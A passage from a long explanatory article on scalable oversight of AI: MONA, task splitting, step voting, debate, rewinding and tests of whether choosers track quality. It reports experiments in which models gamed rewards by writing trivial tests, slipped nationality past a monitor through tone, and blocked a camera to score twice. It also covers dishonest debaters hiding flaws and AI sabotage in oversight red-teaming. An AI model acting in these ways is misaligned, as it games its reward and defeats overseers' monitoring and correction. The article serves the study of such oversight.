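Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8 if the earlier steps are right. A complete solution is then right 11 per cent of the time, and four complete solutions give a 37 per cent chance that at least one is right. With the same forty steps, the model could instead generate four candidates for each step. At least one of the four is right 99.8 per cent of the time, so a perfect chooser would reach a correct solution 98 per cent of the time. If the chooser keeps a wrong step 5 per cent of the time, the success rate falls to 60 per cent, still well above 37. But the chooser has to make ten choices instead of one,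 and has to recognise a good step before the solution is complete.

In training, this approach is called process supervision. The model receives feedback on each step, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. If a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, outcome supervision still rewards it, but process supervision marks both steps as wrong. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) credit the idea to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and note that Lightman and colleagues (2023) studied it further.

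Researchers have since used step-level rewards for many other tasks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists methods that reward individual tool calls, and programming methods that combine step scores with test results. The survey also warns that models can learn to exploit the reward model. Scoring each step gives them more opportunities to do so.

A step can also be correct without being useful. Every line of a proof may be valid while the proof gets no closer to its conclusion, so the chooser has to judge both whether a step is right and what it contributes. One way to judge its contribution is to complete the solution several times from that step and count the successes. This works when the measure of success is reliable. Otherwise, the step also gets credit for helping the model cheat later.

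### Approving a step before its outcome

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, to avoid this kind of cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to take the action a, in situation s, that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA trains it to maximise

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and she gives it without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to her in advance. Later rewards don't affect how the model is trained on the current step, much as each summary's reward in the book experiment depended only on that summary.

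In one experiment, a language model had to write tests for a programming task and then a program that passed them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. Suppose good tests and trivial tests both earn 1 point, and the program then earns 0.6 points if the tests were good and 1 point if they were trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model on the total reward, which is 1.6 for good tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to write trivial tests. If the overseer also rewarded coverage, the model would have a reason to write good ones.

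The results followed this pattern. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on the separate tests. Both models were trained with the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

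The second experiment used invented loan applications. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

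In the third, a simple computer agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and score twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box. When the researchers let the agent plan further ahead, it became more likely to block the camera.

These are small, deliberately constructed tests, and two of them have only two steps. They show that the method can work, but not how it would perform on long tasks with less obvious ways to cheat.

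### How the overseer decides

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. The safest rule is to approve an action only if it would help her complete the task herself, but the model then can't use any plan she couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be better for her to estimate how useful the action is if the model continues, without seeing what it does next. This helps because a plan is often easier to judge than to produce.

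She can also ask a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, but then she has to trust its motives. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone how the model would get it, so the overseer would approve the cheating.

Basing approval on actual outcomes removes most of the benefit. In another version of the loan experiment, a separate, fixed model made the loan decision from the rewritten application, and the researchers set the approval according to the result. The model in training learned to pass nationality to the fixed model, so the cheating returned.

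MONA also cannot prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers without solving the problem. The overseer therefore has to be able to judge each step accurately, and the operator has to make each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself.

The method can also rule out excellent plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to leading players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. The rules of Go determine who won, so there is no reason to accept this limitation there. Accepting it makes more sense when the final reward is unreliable and the model may find plans whose harm nobody recognises. In January 2025 MONA's developers considered it probably unnecessary for the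 systems of that time.

People would usually have to train a model to give the approvals, because there are too many steps to judge by hand. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the game with the boxes. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with exact approvals never led to cheating and produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. With Heath's best learned approvals, the agent never cheated either, but it did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task hasn't had much chance to learn to cheat, so the result doesn't yet show that learned approvals are safe.

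### Which tasks suit splitting

Checking the references in a long report is a good task to split. A person can check each reference without reading the rest of the report, the answer fits on one line, and a false reference is a fault wherever it appears. Finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document is harder to split. People can look for risks section by section, but they may miss a risk that arises only when two sections are combined.

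A task suits splitting if it meets the following conditions:

- Each piece contains enough context for someone to do it or judge it.
- The answers are much shorter than the material they cover, but keep what the next level needs. A theme that builds up through small hints across a whole novel fails this condition.
- Good answers to the pieces lead to a good answer to the whole.
- The pieces are alike, so that choices about some of them can train a model to do the others. In the book experiment, every node was a summary.
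- In a sequence of steps, someone can see the merit of a step when the model proposes it.

Wu and colleagues call it an open question how many natural tasks can be split this way. Christiano and colleagues add that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, so they discard the tree after training.

An operator can test a proposed split on tasks small enough for people to judge in full. One group chooses between candidates after reading all the material, and another group chooses after reading only the answers to the subtasks. If people in different groups agree about as often as people within the first group do, the split loses little of the information that matters for the choice.

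### Models that learn how to split a task

A fixed program can divide a book into passages, but most tasks have no obvious structure to follow. Recent work lets the model decide how to divide the task. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that examine a long input, divide up the work and call further copies of a model to do the parts. The first split had an important effect on the final result, although the models often recovered from a bad one. Showing a model examples of this process improved its first split, even when the examples came from an unrelated task.

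*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) tested a model on chains of four tasks in which the answer to each task led to the next. The model learned to solve the first task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, which did the same. Each copy could use what the model had learned about single tasks without keeping the whole history in its context.

The closest work to choosing among candidates at single nodes is *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Before the model delegates a subtask to a copy of itself, it writes a short list of weighted criteria for success, which it cannot change later to fit the result. If a completed subtask fully meets a criterion with weight 0.6 and half meets one with weight 0.4, it scores 0.8. To train the model to write useful criteria, the researchers ran the same subtask several times and rewarded criteria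 that ranked verified successes above failures.

The model also received a reward for how it split the task. If the whole task succeeded, each delegation earned credit equal to the share of leaf tasks under it. For example, delegating work that led to six of eight leaf tasks earned 0.75. This reward raised the average success rate from 60 to 65 per cent in a text game where the subtasks depended on one another, but it made no clear difference in a crafting game. It is also a crude measure of a good split, because a parent that hands its entire task to one copy gets full credit.

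In the text game, the researchers then drew two candidates at each node and kept the one that better met the criteria, working from the leaves upward. Average success rose from 65.1 to 67.5 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. On the hardest tasks it rose from 23 to 29 per cent. Selection did not help an untrained model, which never solved any of the harder tasks, so there were no good candidates to choose. The experiments used one small model and two artificial games, so they provide little evidence about larger models or real work.

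Other researchers keep the subtasks fixed and improve the feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha (2026) argue that a single score for a long task doesn't show which of the model's skills was responsible for the result. Their method divides the score among the subtasks and gives most of the credit or blame to the steps where each subtask mattered.

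A split can help a model succeed without helping people supervise it. Lyu and colleagues rewarded a split only when a program found that the whole task had succeeded, so the reward didn't favour subtasks that a person could understand or judge. An operator who wants people to choose at the nodes could show labellers a sample of the model's subtasks and reward splits whose subtasks the labellers can judge.

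## How errors spread through a tree of choices

Splitting a task makes each choice easier, but it also creates more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each step is right 99 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. All the steps succeed with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

Errors can do less damage than this, because a wrong answer low in the tree doesn't always spoil the answer above it. Suppose a tree has 100 leaf tasks, ten tasks above them and one at the top. Each task goes wrong by itself 1 per cent of the time, and each wrong answer spoils the answer above it with probability w. A task with ten inputs then succeeds with probability 0.99 × (1 − wx)^10, where x is the error rate one level down.

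| w | Errors at the leaves | Errors in the middle | Errors at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 1% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

While errors are rare, they multiply from level to level if the number of inputs per task times w, the chance that one wrong input makes the answer wrong, is above 1. They level off if the product is below 1. With ten inputs per task, w therefore has to stay under 10 per cent. An operator can estimate w by planting errors in the inputs to some composition tasks and counting how often the answers come out wrong.

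In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B split a problem, solve the pieces and merge the results. One problem was to join a certain letter from each word in a list. Errors in the pieces often carried over into the merged answer, although the model could repair some of them when the prompt invited it to fix mistakes while merging. Splitting also helped only on long lists. When the prompts included examples of the same task and computation was matched, splitting overtook the best alternative somewhere between 20 and 50 words. On shorter lists the model rarely failed without splitting, so the extra steps could improve little and added chances for error.

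### Voting on every step

Voting reduces the error rate of each step before a mistake can spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. The model answers the same step repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and the same wrong answer whenever it fails. Take any run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every vote. Now the wrong answer wins by k, and the swapped run is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. The ratio is the same for every run, so

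P(the right answer wins) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, a step fails about once in a million times, and all 1,000 steps succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time. The vote needs about k/(2p − 1) answers per step, or 3.06 here, so the task takes roughly three times as much compute as a single pass. The success rate is higher still if the model's mistakes differ from one another, because the wrong votes are then split among several answers.

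The required margin k grows logarithmically with the number of steps s, so the total compute grows in proportion to s ln s. At p = 0.99, a 95 per cent chance of finishing without an error requires k = 3 for 1,000 steps and k = 4 for a million.

However, votes have to be on small pieces, because two 100-step answers count as votes for the same thing only if all 100 steps match. At p = 0.99 and the same margin, voting on blocks of 100 steps takes about 2.7 times as much compute as voting on single steps, and voting on blocks of 1,000 steps takes about 23,000 times as much.

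### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Models that try to write out the whole solution at once usually fail beyond five or six disks.

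The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it for one move at a time.

1. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model returned the next move and the position it led to.
3. A program discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format.
4. The model kept answering until one answer was three votes ahead.
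5. The winning position went into the prompt for the next move.

Every move was correct. In Meyerson and colleagues' earlier tests on sampled moves, the model had been wrong 0.22 per cent of the time, which would produce about 2,300 errors over the full puzzle. According to the formula, a margin of two would have given less than a 1 per cent chance of a flawless run, while a margin of three gave about a 99 per cent chance.

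The projected cost was about $3,500. A reasoning model, o3-mini, made slightly fewer mistakes per move but would have cost $9,400. The price of a single answer is a poor guide to the total cost of getting reliable answers. GPT-4.1-nano had a lower price per token, but it would have cost about $42,000 because it got 36 per cent of moves wrong and so needed a margin of 29.

### When voting confirms the error

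Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time on some step and always makes the same mistake there, the right answer wins the vote 23 per cent of the time at k = 3 and 2 per cent at k = 10. If each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being one that the model consistently gets wrong, voting confirms the error on those steps, so a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time.

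Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors by running the same 10,000 moves twice. No move was wrong both times. But at an error rate of 0.22 per cent, each run contained only about 22 errors, so this check could easily miss a mistake that recurs on one move in 100,000. The full puzzle would contain about ten such moves, and any one of them would have ruined the run.

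There were none, though one move took 18 votes. The paper prints two of the wrong answers for that move. In both, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved the same wrong disk, but it wrote down different resulting positions. Answers counted as the same vote only if both the move and the position matched, so these two were counted separately. With a model that made this mistake more consistently, the wrong answer might have won the vote.

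Discarding suspicious responses also helped. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter ones about one time in a thousand. Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but their errors tended to fall on the same moves. When the researchers allowed long responses and repaired badly formatted ones instead of rejecting them, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would produce.

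The puzzle is a favourable case for several reasons:

- The strategy was in the prompt. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by the company whose laboratory led the work, describes the result as flawless execution of "a known plan".
- The position contains everything that matters for the next move, so a step never needs context from elsewhere.
- A program can tell whether two answers are the same. Two good summaries of a chapter almost never match word for word, so someone has to judge whether they agree, and that judgement can be wrong.
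- The moves are alike and their answers are known, which allowed the researchers to measure p in advance and choose k.

Meyerson and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which the model had to work out for itself how to split up multiplication problems. It proposed ways to divide each problem, voted on them, solved the pieces and voted again on how to combine the results. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. The model was not given a strategy in this test, but multiplication still has exact answers and a well-known way to divide the work.

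### What went wrong with the books

Summarising a novel has none of these advantages. In the OpenAI experiment that summarised books level by level, labellers rated the summaries of whole books significantly lower than the summaries from any of the individual subtasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors from every level accumulating in the final summary.

The labelling contributed to the problem because labellers compared each summary only with the text the model had been given. A summary that faithfully repeated a false statement from the level below could therefore get full marks. The false statement lost marks only at the node where it first appeared, and only if the labeller judged that node. People who had read the book saw all of these errors together.

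Some errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Voting would probably not have fixed this, since marriage is the natural reading of the passage alone. In a mystery novel, the context that reveals an ordinary detail to be a clue may come hundreds of pages later.

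Details that should have been dropped can also survive into the final summary. The imitation-trained model's highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* was only a few sentences long, and two of them were about a woman called Laura who had breast cancer. She may well have belonged in a summary of the passage where she appears, but not in one of the whole book.

The model's inputs also drifted away from its training data. An earlier model had written the lower summaries it trained on, but in use it worked from summaries it had written itself. Each round of training changed the inputs again. The drift was worse higher in the tree and later in the book, though Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically.

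Training on the whole tree did not correct such problems. It did no better than training on only the opening part of each book, both in human ratings and in two automatic tests. One test used the summaries to answer questions about stories, and the other compared them with existing book summaries. On most measures in both tests, the large model trained on the opening part scored slightly higher.

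Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons. They did little tuning of the largest models because of the cost. Comparisons high in the tree were noisier because the input summaries were worse. The sampling may also have been wrong, since only about a third of the tasks in whole-tree reinforcement learning were leaf tasks, which make up about nine tenths of the tasks in a book. The better of the two large whole-tree models improved at the higher level but got worse lower down, and its book summaries were about as good as before. This doesn't explain the later model, which was worse at every level.

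The question-answering test gives a rough idea of how much information the last merge loses. On a measure of overlap with the reference answers, the score fell from 21.0 with the summaries one level below the top to 18.5 with the final summary. Some loss is unavoidable because the final summary is shorter.

The tree makes errors easier to trace. If the final summary contains a strange claim, a person can follow it down through the lower summaries to the original passage, though this doesn't help with omissions.

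### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the book experiment, a person who read the right page could find the mistake. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder problem, in which an argument has so many steps that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the wrong one, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is false.

For example, a computer can quickly prove that a number of several hundred digits is not prime, even though finding its factors may be far beyond any computer. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, and splits the claim into 1,000 parts, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. The ranges only need to run up to the number's square root, so if the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one part is false. The honest debater knows that one part is false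 but cannot say which. A judge who checks one part at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of picking a true one.

The honest debater can win this debate by showing the judge the quick proof. But many questions have no such shortcut, and then the judge has only a long argument on one side and the claim that "there must be a mistake somewhere" on the other. The judge cannot reject an argument just for being long, because if the number were prime, a true argument could have the same 1,000 parts and an objector could make the same claim.

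*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) describes an asymmetry that helps explain the difficulty. Suppose a checker reports whether all the steps in a group are right. A positive report shows that every step is right, but a negative report identifies a wrong step only if every other step in the group is already known to be right. For example, if steps 1 and 2 pass together and steps 1, 2 and 3 fail together, step 3 is wrong. If a group of 1,000 steps fails and nothing else is known, any of them could be wrong.

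Overlapping checks can therefore locate many errors if someone can carry them out on small groups. In the example with the large number, even a small group of ranges may be too large to search. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's theory also assumes that a checker reports correctly or not at all, so it doesn't cover checkers that are confidently wrong or that share errors.

Training on people's choices between such arguments would reward flaws that are hard to find, whether or not the model intends to hide anything.

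### Estimating how likely each step is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a way around the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

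In the example with 1,000 ranges, the estimator can give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of being free of factors and still maintain that the number is not prime. To win, the prover would have to show that some of these estimates are clearly wrong. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't do much better than the estimator. A prover can no longer win just by making an argument too complicated for anyone to follow.

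But some true arguments also become hard to defend. If the number is prime, the estimator can give the same 99.9 per cent for every range. Each estimate is then wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for the prover to exploit. The protocol therefore assumes that a true claim has a *stable* argument, whose conclusion does not depend on such small differences in the probabilities. Under that assumption, an honest debater can provably win without much more computation than its opponent. Nobody knows how many of the questions people want to settle have stable arguments.

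### Rewinding the model

Debate also assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, drop that assumption. In their method, whoever runs the model saves its state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

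Suppose a company wants to know whether hundreds of pages of records show that it broke a certain law. A fixed procedure combines many small human judgements about the records into a verdict, and a model predicts that verdict. A simplified version of the check on this prediction works as follows.

1. The model works out every small judgement and how they combine into the verdict, without sending any of this to the checker.
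2. The checker saves the model's state.
3. The checker asks for one piece of the work, restores the saved state and asks for another, until it has tested whether the judgements really lead to the claimed verdict.
4. In the same way, the checker asks for a few randomly chosen judgements and has a person make the same judgements independently.

Random checks are enough only if a false verdict requires many false judgements. Guan and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the judgements never changes its output. To claim a wrong output, the model must therefore get more than that fraction wrong, and the probability that k random checks all miss the errors is below (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.05, 59 checks catch a false claim at least 95 per cent of the time. The number of checks needed depends on ε, not on the total number of judgements.

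The guarantee holds against a dishonest model with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't rely on cryptography. But it needs several things:

- The computation must be robust. The argument about the prime number is not, since changing one of the 1,000 answers changes the conclusion. Rewinding therefore doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments in general.
- The checker must control the machine. A model that can write notes to storage outside the saved state could remember earlier questions, and the guarantee would fail.
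- Someone must write the procedure out in full, as a circuit of simple logical operations and requests for judgements. The checker has to read all of it once, and can then reuse this preparation for many inputs.
- The human judgements have to be good enough to serve as the standard.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on circuits that combine between 256 and about 67 million judgements from a simple program that recognises handwritten digits. The checker typically needed about 76 judgements and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. By the formula above, 76 checks make the chance that small only if more than about 30 per cent of the judgements would have to be false to make the result false, so these circuits were probably very robust. The method saved judgements at every size except perhaps the smallest, but it saved running time only above about seven million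 judgements. At the largest size it took an eighth as long as the whole computation. If each judgement takes a person ten minutes, the saving in judgements matters far more than the running time.

The experiment tests efficiency on an artificial task, so it doesn't show how often real questions are robust. A verdict about a company might be robust if it is based on the general pattern of the company's records, but not if it depends on one incriminating email.

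### Chains of overseers

Errors can also build up along a chain of supervisors. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and so on. If a dishonest model passes at any level, every later check depends on that model.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats each level of such a chain as a game between the overseer and the model it supervises, and gives both players Elo ratings, as in chess. A player's rating in the game rises with its general ability, but is flat for players too weak to play at all and for those already near the maximum.

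A simple version of the model shows why adding levels can help or hurt. Suppose the final model is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and the operator divides the gap evenly among the levels. The table shows the chance that every level succeeds, first when the game favours neither side and then when its rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage.

| Levels | No advantage | 400-point advantage |
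|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Without an advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every level, so each new level lowers the chance of success. With an advantage, two levels do better than one because each gap is smaller, but with more than two levels, the extra chances to fail outweigh that benefit.

Engels and colleagues fitted their model to games between existing language models and calculated the success rate of nested oversight for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

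| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game with hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, finding a hidden weakness in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the gap is larger. Even in the most favourable game, oversight fails almost half the time.

These percentages are calculated from fitted curves, not from building the chains and counting failures, and they depend on the rules of each game. Better tools for the overseer, such as a program that tests the code, could raise them. The calculation multiplies the success rates of the levels, which assumes that the levels fail independently. If the overseers share a blind spot, adding levels will protect the operator less than the calculation suggests.

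## Testing whether the choices still track quality

An operator can carry out every step of the procedure and still get picks that are no better than random. The ordinary records won't show this, because they contain the chooser's verdicts and not the true quality of the candidates. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points to a simple case. Nobody can tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced without looking up the references, which is the laborious part.

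### Four causes of a weak signal

Suppose a model translates a Japanese contract into English sixteen times, and an editor who reads no Japanese picks the version she thinks is best. Her choice could be poor for four reasons.

- The set contains no good candidate. All sixteen translations get the liability clause wrong. The symptom is that gold labels find nothing acceptable in most sets, and a bilingual lawyer choosing from the same sets does no better.
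- The chooser cannot see the difference. One translation has the clause right, but nothing in the English reveals which. Her picks are then about as good as random ones, and they often change if she sees the same set again in a new order.
- The chooser prefers something other than quality. She goes for the smoothest English. Her choices are consistent and other editors agree with them, but gold labels contradict them in the same direction each time.
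- Selection has gone too far. Among four translations, smooth English may be a fair sign of care. Among a thousand, the smoothest may be one that paraphrases every difficult clause. Quality rises at first as candidates or rounds of training are added, then falls while the scores keep rising.

Gold labels for every candidate in a set help separate these cases. Let R be the success rate of a random candidate, C the success rate of the picks, and V the coverage, meaning the fraction of sets with at least one successful candidate. The chooser achieves a share (C − R)/(V − R) of the possible improvement. If V is low, the problem is the candidates. If V is high and the share is near zero, the chooser either cannot distinguish quality or is selecting for something else, and repeating some choices will help show which. If the share is high with four candidates but low with sixty-four, selection pressure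 is too strong.

Cieślak and Łubiński measured this share for a system that answered school maths problems and chose among 16 attempts. Before training, R was 30 per cent, C was 73 and V was 87, so the picks achieved 76 per cent of the possible improvement. Training more than doubled the generator's accuracy, raising R to 65 per cent, and raised V to 93. But the chosen answers became less accurate, with C falling to 67 per cent and the share to 9 per cent.

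### Comparing picks with random picks

The easiest test doesn't require labeling every candidate in a set. For each task, the operator shows a better-informed judge the chooser's pick and another candidate drawn at random from the same set, without revealing which is which. If the chooser's picks are unrelated to quality, the judge will prefer them about half the time.

The number of comparisons depends on how far the win rate p is from one half. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it is about

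n = [(0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5)]².

This gives about 35 comparisons if the chooser is right 73 per cent of the time, 194 at 60 per cent, and 785 at 55 per cent. At ten minutes each, as in the WebGPT project, 35 comparisons take about six hours and 785 take about 130 hours. A 55–45 split becomes statistically significant at nearly 400 labels, but a chooser that is right 55 per cent of the time has only an even chance of producing a split at least that large in 400 labels, so the test needs about twice as many.

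A trial of 35 comparisons can therefore confirm a strong signal, but if it finds nothing, a weak signal may still be there.

Mistakes by the judge increase the number of comparisons needed. If the picks are really better 74 per cent of the time and the judge is right about 83 per cent of pairs, the picks will appear to win 66 per cent of the time (0.83 × 0.74 + 0.17 × 0.26), and the test will need about 76 comparisons. A judge who shared the chooser's tastes would be a worse problem. A second editor who reads no Japanese would also prefer smooth English, so the picks would win easily even if they were less accurate.

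### Planting known flaws

The operator can test the chooser without a judge by inserting a flaw into a copy of a sound candidate and asking the chooser to pick between the two. The critique experiments with summaries and code used flaws planted this way. If the chooser picks the sound version in all 29 of 29 such pairs, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it misses flaws of this kind less than 10 per cent of the time.

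Planted flaws can also show whether the chooser's taste is the problem. In half the pairs, the operator gives the flawed copy something the chooser might like, such as smoother prose or a compliment to the reader. If she rejects 90 per cent of the plain flawed copies and only 60 per cent of the attractive ones, she can see the flaws but gives them too little weight.

The test covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant, and errors that survive training may look different. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a more demanding version, oversight red-teaming, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2026. An organisation directs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether the oversight it uses in production catches this.

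Asking choosers to explain their picks is a poor substitute for these tests. According to a summary of *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people and AI judges often failed to notice when an experimenter had swapped their choice for the opposite one. Standard measures of reward-model quality did not reveal the swapped labels either.

### Scoring a sample against gold labels

Gold labels are harder to get because each item needs an expert, a reliable test or a long investigation. A random sample of 100 labelled choices estimates accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 5. Labellers shouldn't know which candidate the chooser picked.

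The operator should label the candidates that won as well as a random sample of pairs, because errors among the highest scores matter most when n is large.

### Using experts to check non-experts

None of these tests shows what a procedure would do on tasks that nobody in charge understands. Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in 2021 to approach that question, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The non-experts then use the model to do the task as reliably as they can, without help from experts or expert-written reference works. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the result.

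The design has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model or their use of it until they believe it performs well. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the oversight method and start again. The aim is to find a method that lets non-experts succeed on their first attempt, so the experts are no longer needed.

The 2022 experiment simplified this in two ways. People could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Two groups of five people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions alone and 100 with the help of a 52-billion-parameter model. One group had exam questions, many of them specialised. The other had questions about stories of around 5,000 words and got five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story.

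| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best setting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

The model's best setting was itself a form of best-of-n. The model wrote 20 lines of reasoning and answered from the one a reward model picked.

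People's confidence when using the model was a poor guide to whether they were right. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, its answer was right on 81 per cent of exam questions and 88 per cent of reading questions. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims about subjects they knew too little about to check.

Several choices made the test easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. In real oversight, knowing when a method has become reliable is a large part of the difficulty. This feedback may not have helped much, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 per cent on average between the first and second halves of the work. The researchers also excluded two people, one from each group, who had scored 84 and 89 per cent alone, above the model's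 best result. Such people don't fit the design, but excluding them removes the cases in which the model's help was least likely to be useful.

The company with the Japanese contract could run a small version of this test. Editors who read no Japanese would settle on a procedure and make all their picks before bilingual lawyers marked any of them. This would show how well the procedure works where lawyers can still check it. Applying the result to a text that no lawyer understands would still be an extrapolation.

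### Waiting for outcomes

Outcomes are the most direct evidence of quality and usually the slowest to arrive. For each defect that appears after release, an operator can record who approved it and how long it took to surface. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calls a proposal of this kind a lagging indicator, because the damage may already have happened by then.

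Research ideas are a good test because people choose among them before knowing which will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one idea about language models, assigned at random within their preferred topics. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

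Before anyone had tried the ideas, experts gave the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. Someone choosing by the first scores would have favoured the AI ideas, which turned out no better and perhaps worse.

After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores dropped significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures used in both rounds. The final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. The second round of scores was still a matter of opinion, though reviewers now had experimental results and code. For individual ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was mostly weak. Si and colleagues paid the people who carried out the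 ideas about $114,000 in wages and bonuses, not counting the costs of computing and reviews, so few operators could repeat this test often.

Outcomes are easier to get from published results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which idea in each pair had done better on most benchmarks. For 45 pairs about language, five researchers with relevant backgrounds gave forecasts, spending about nine minutes each. The majority forecast was right on 22 pairs, or 49 per cent.

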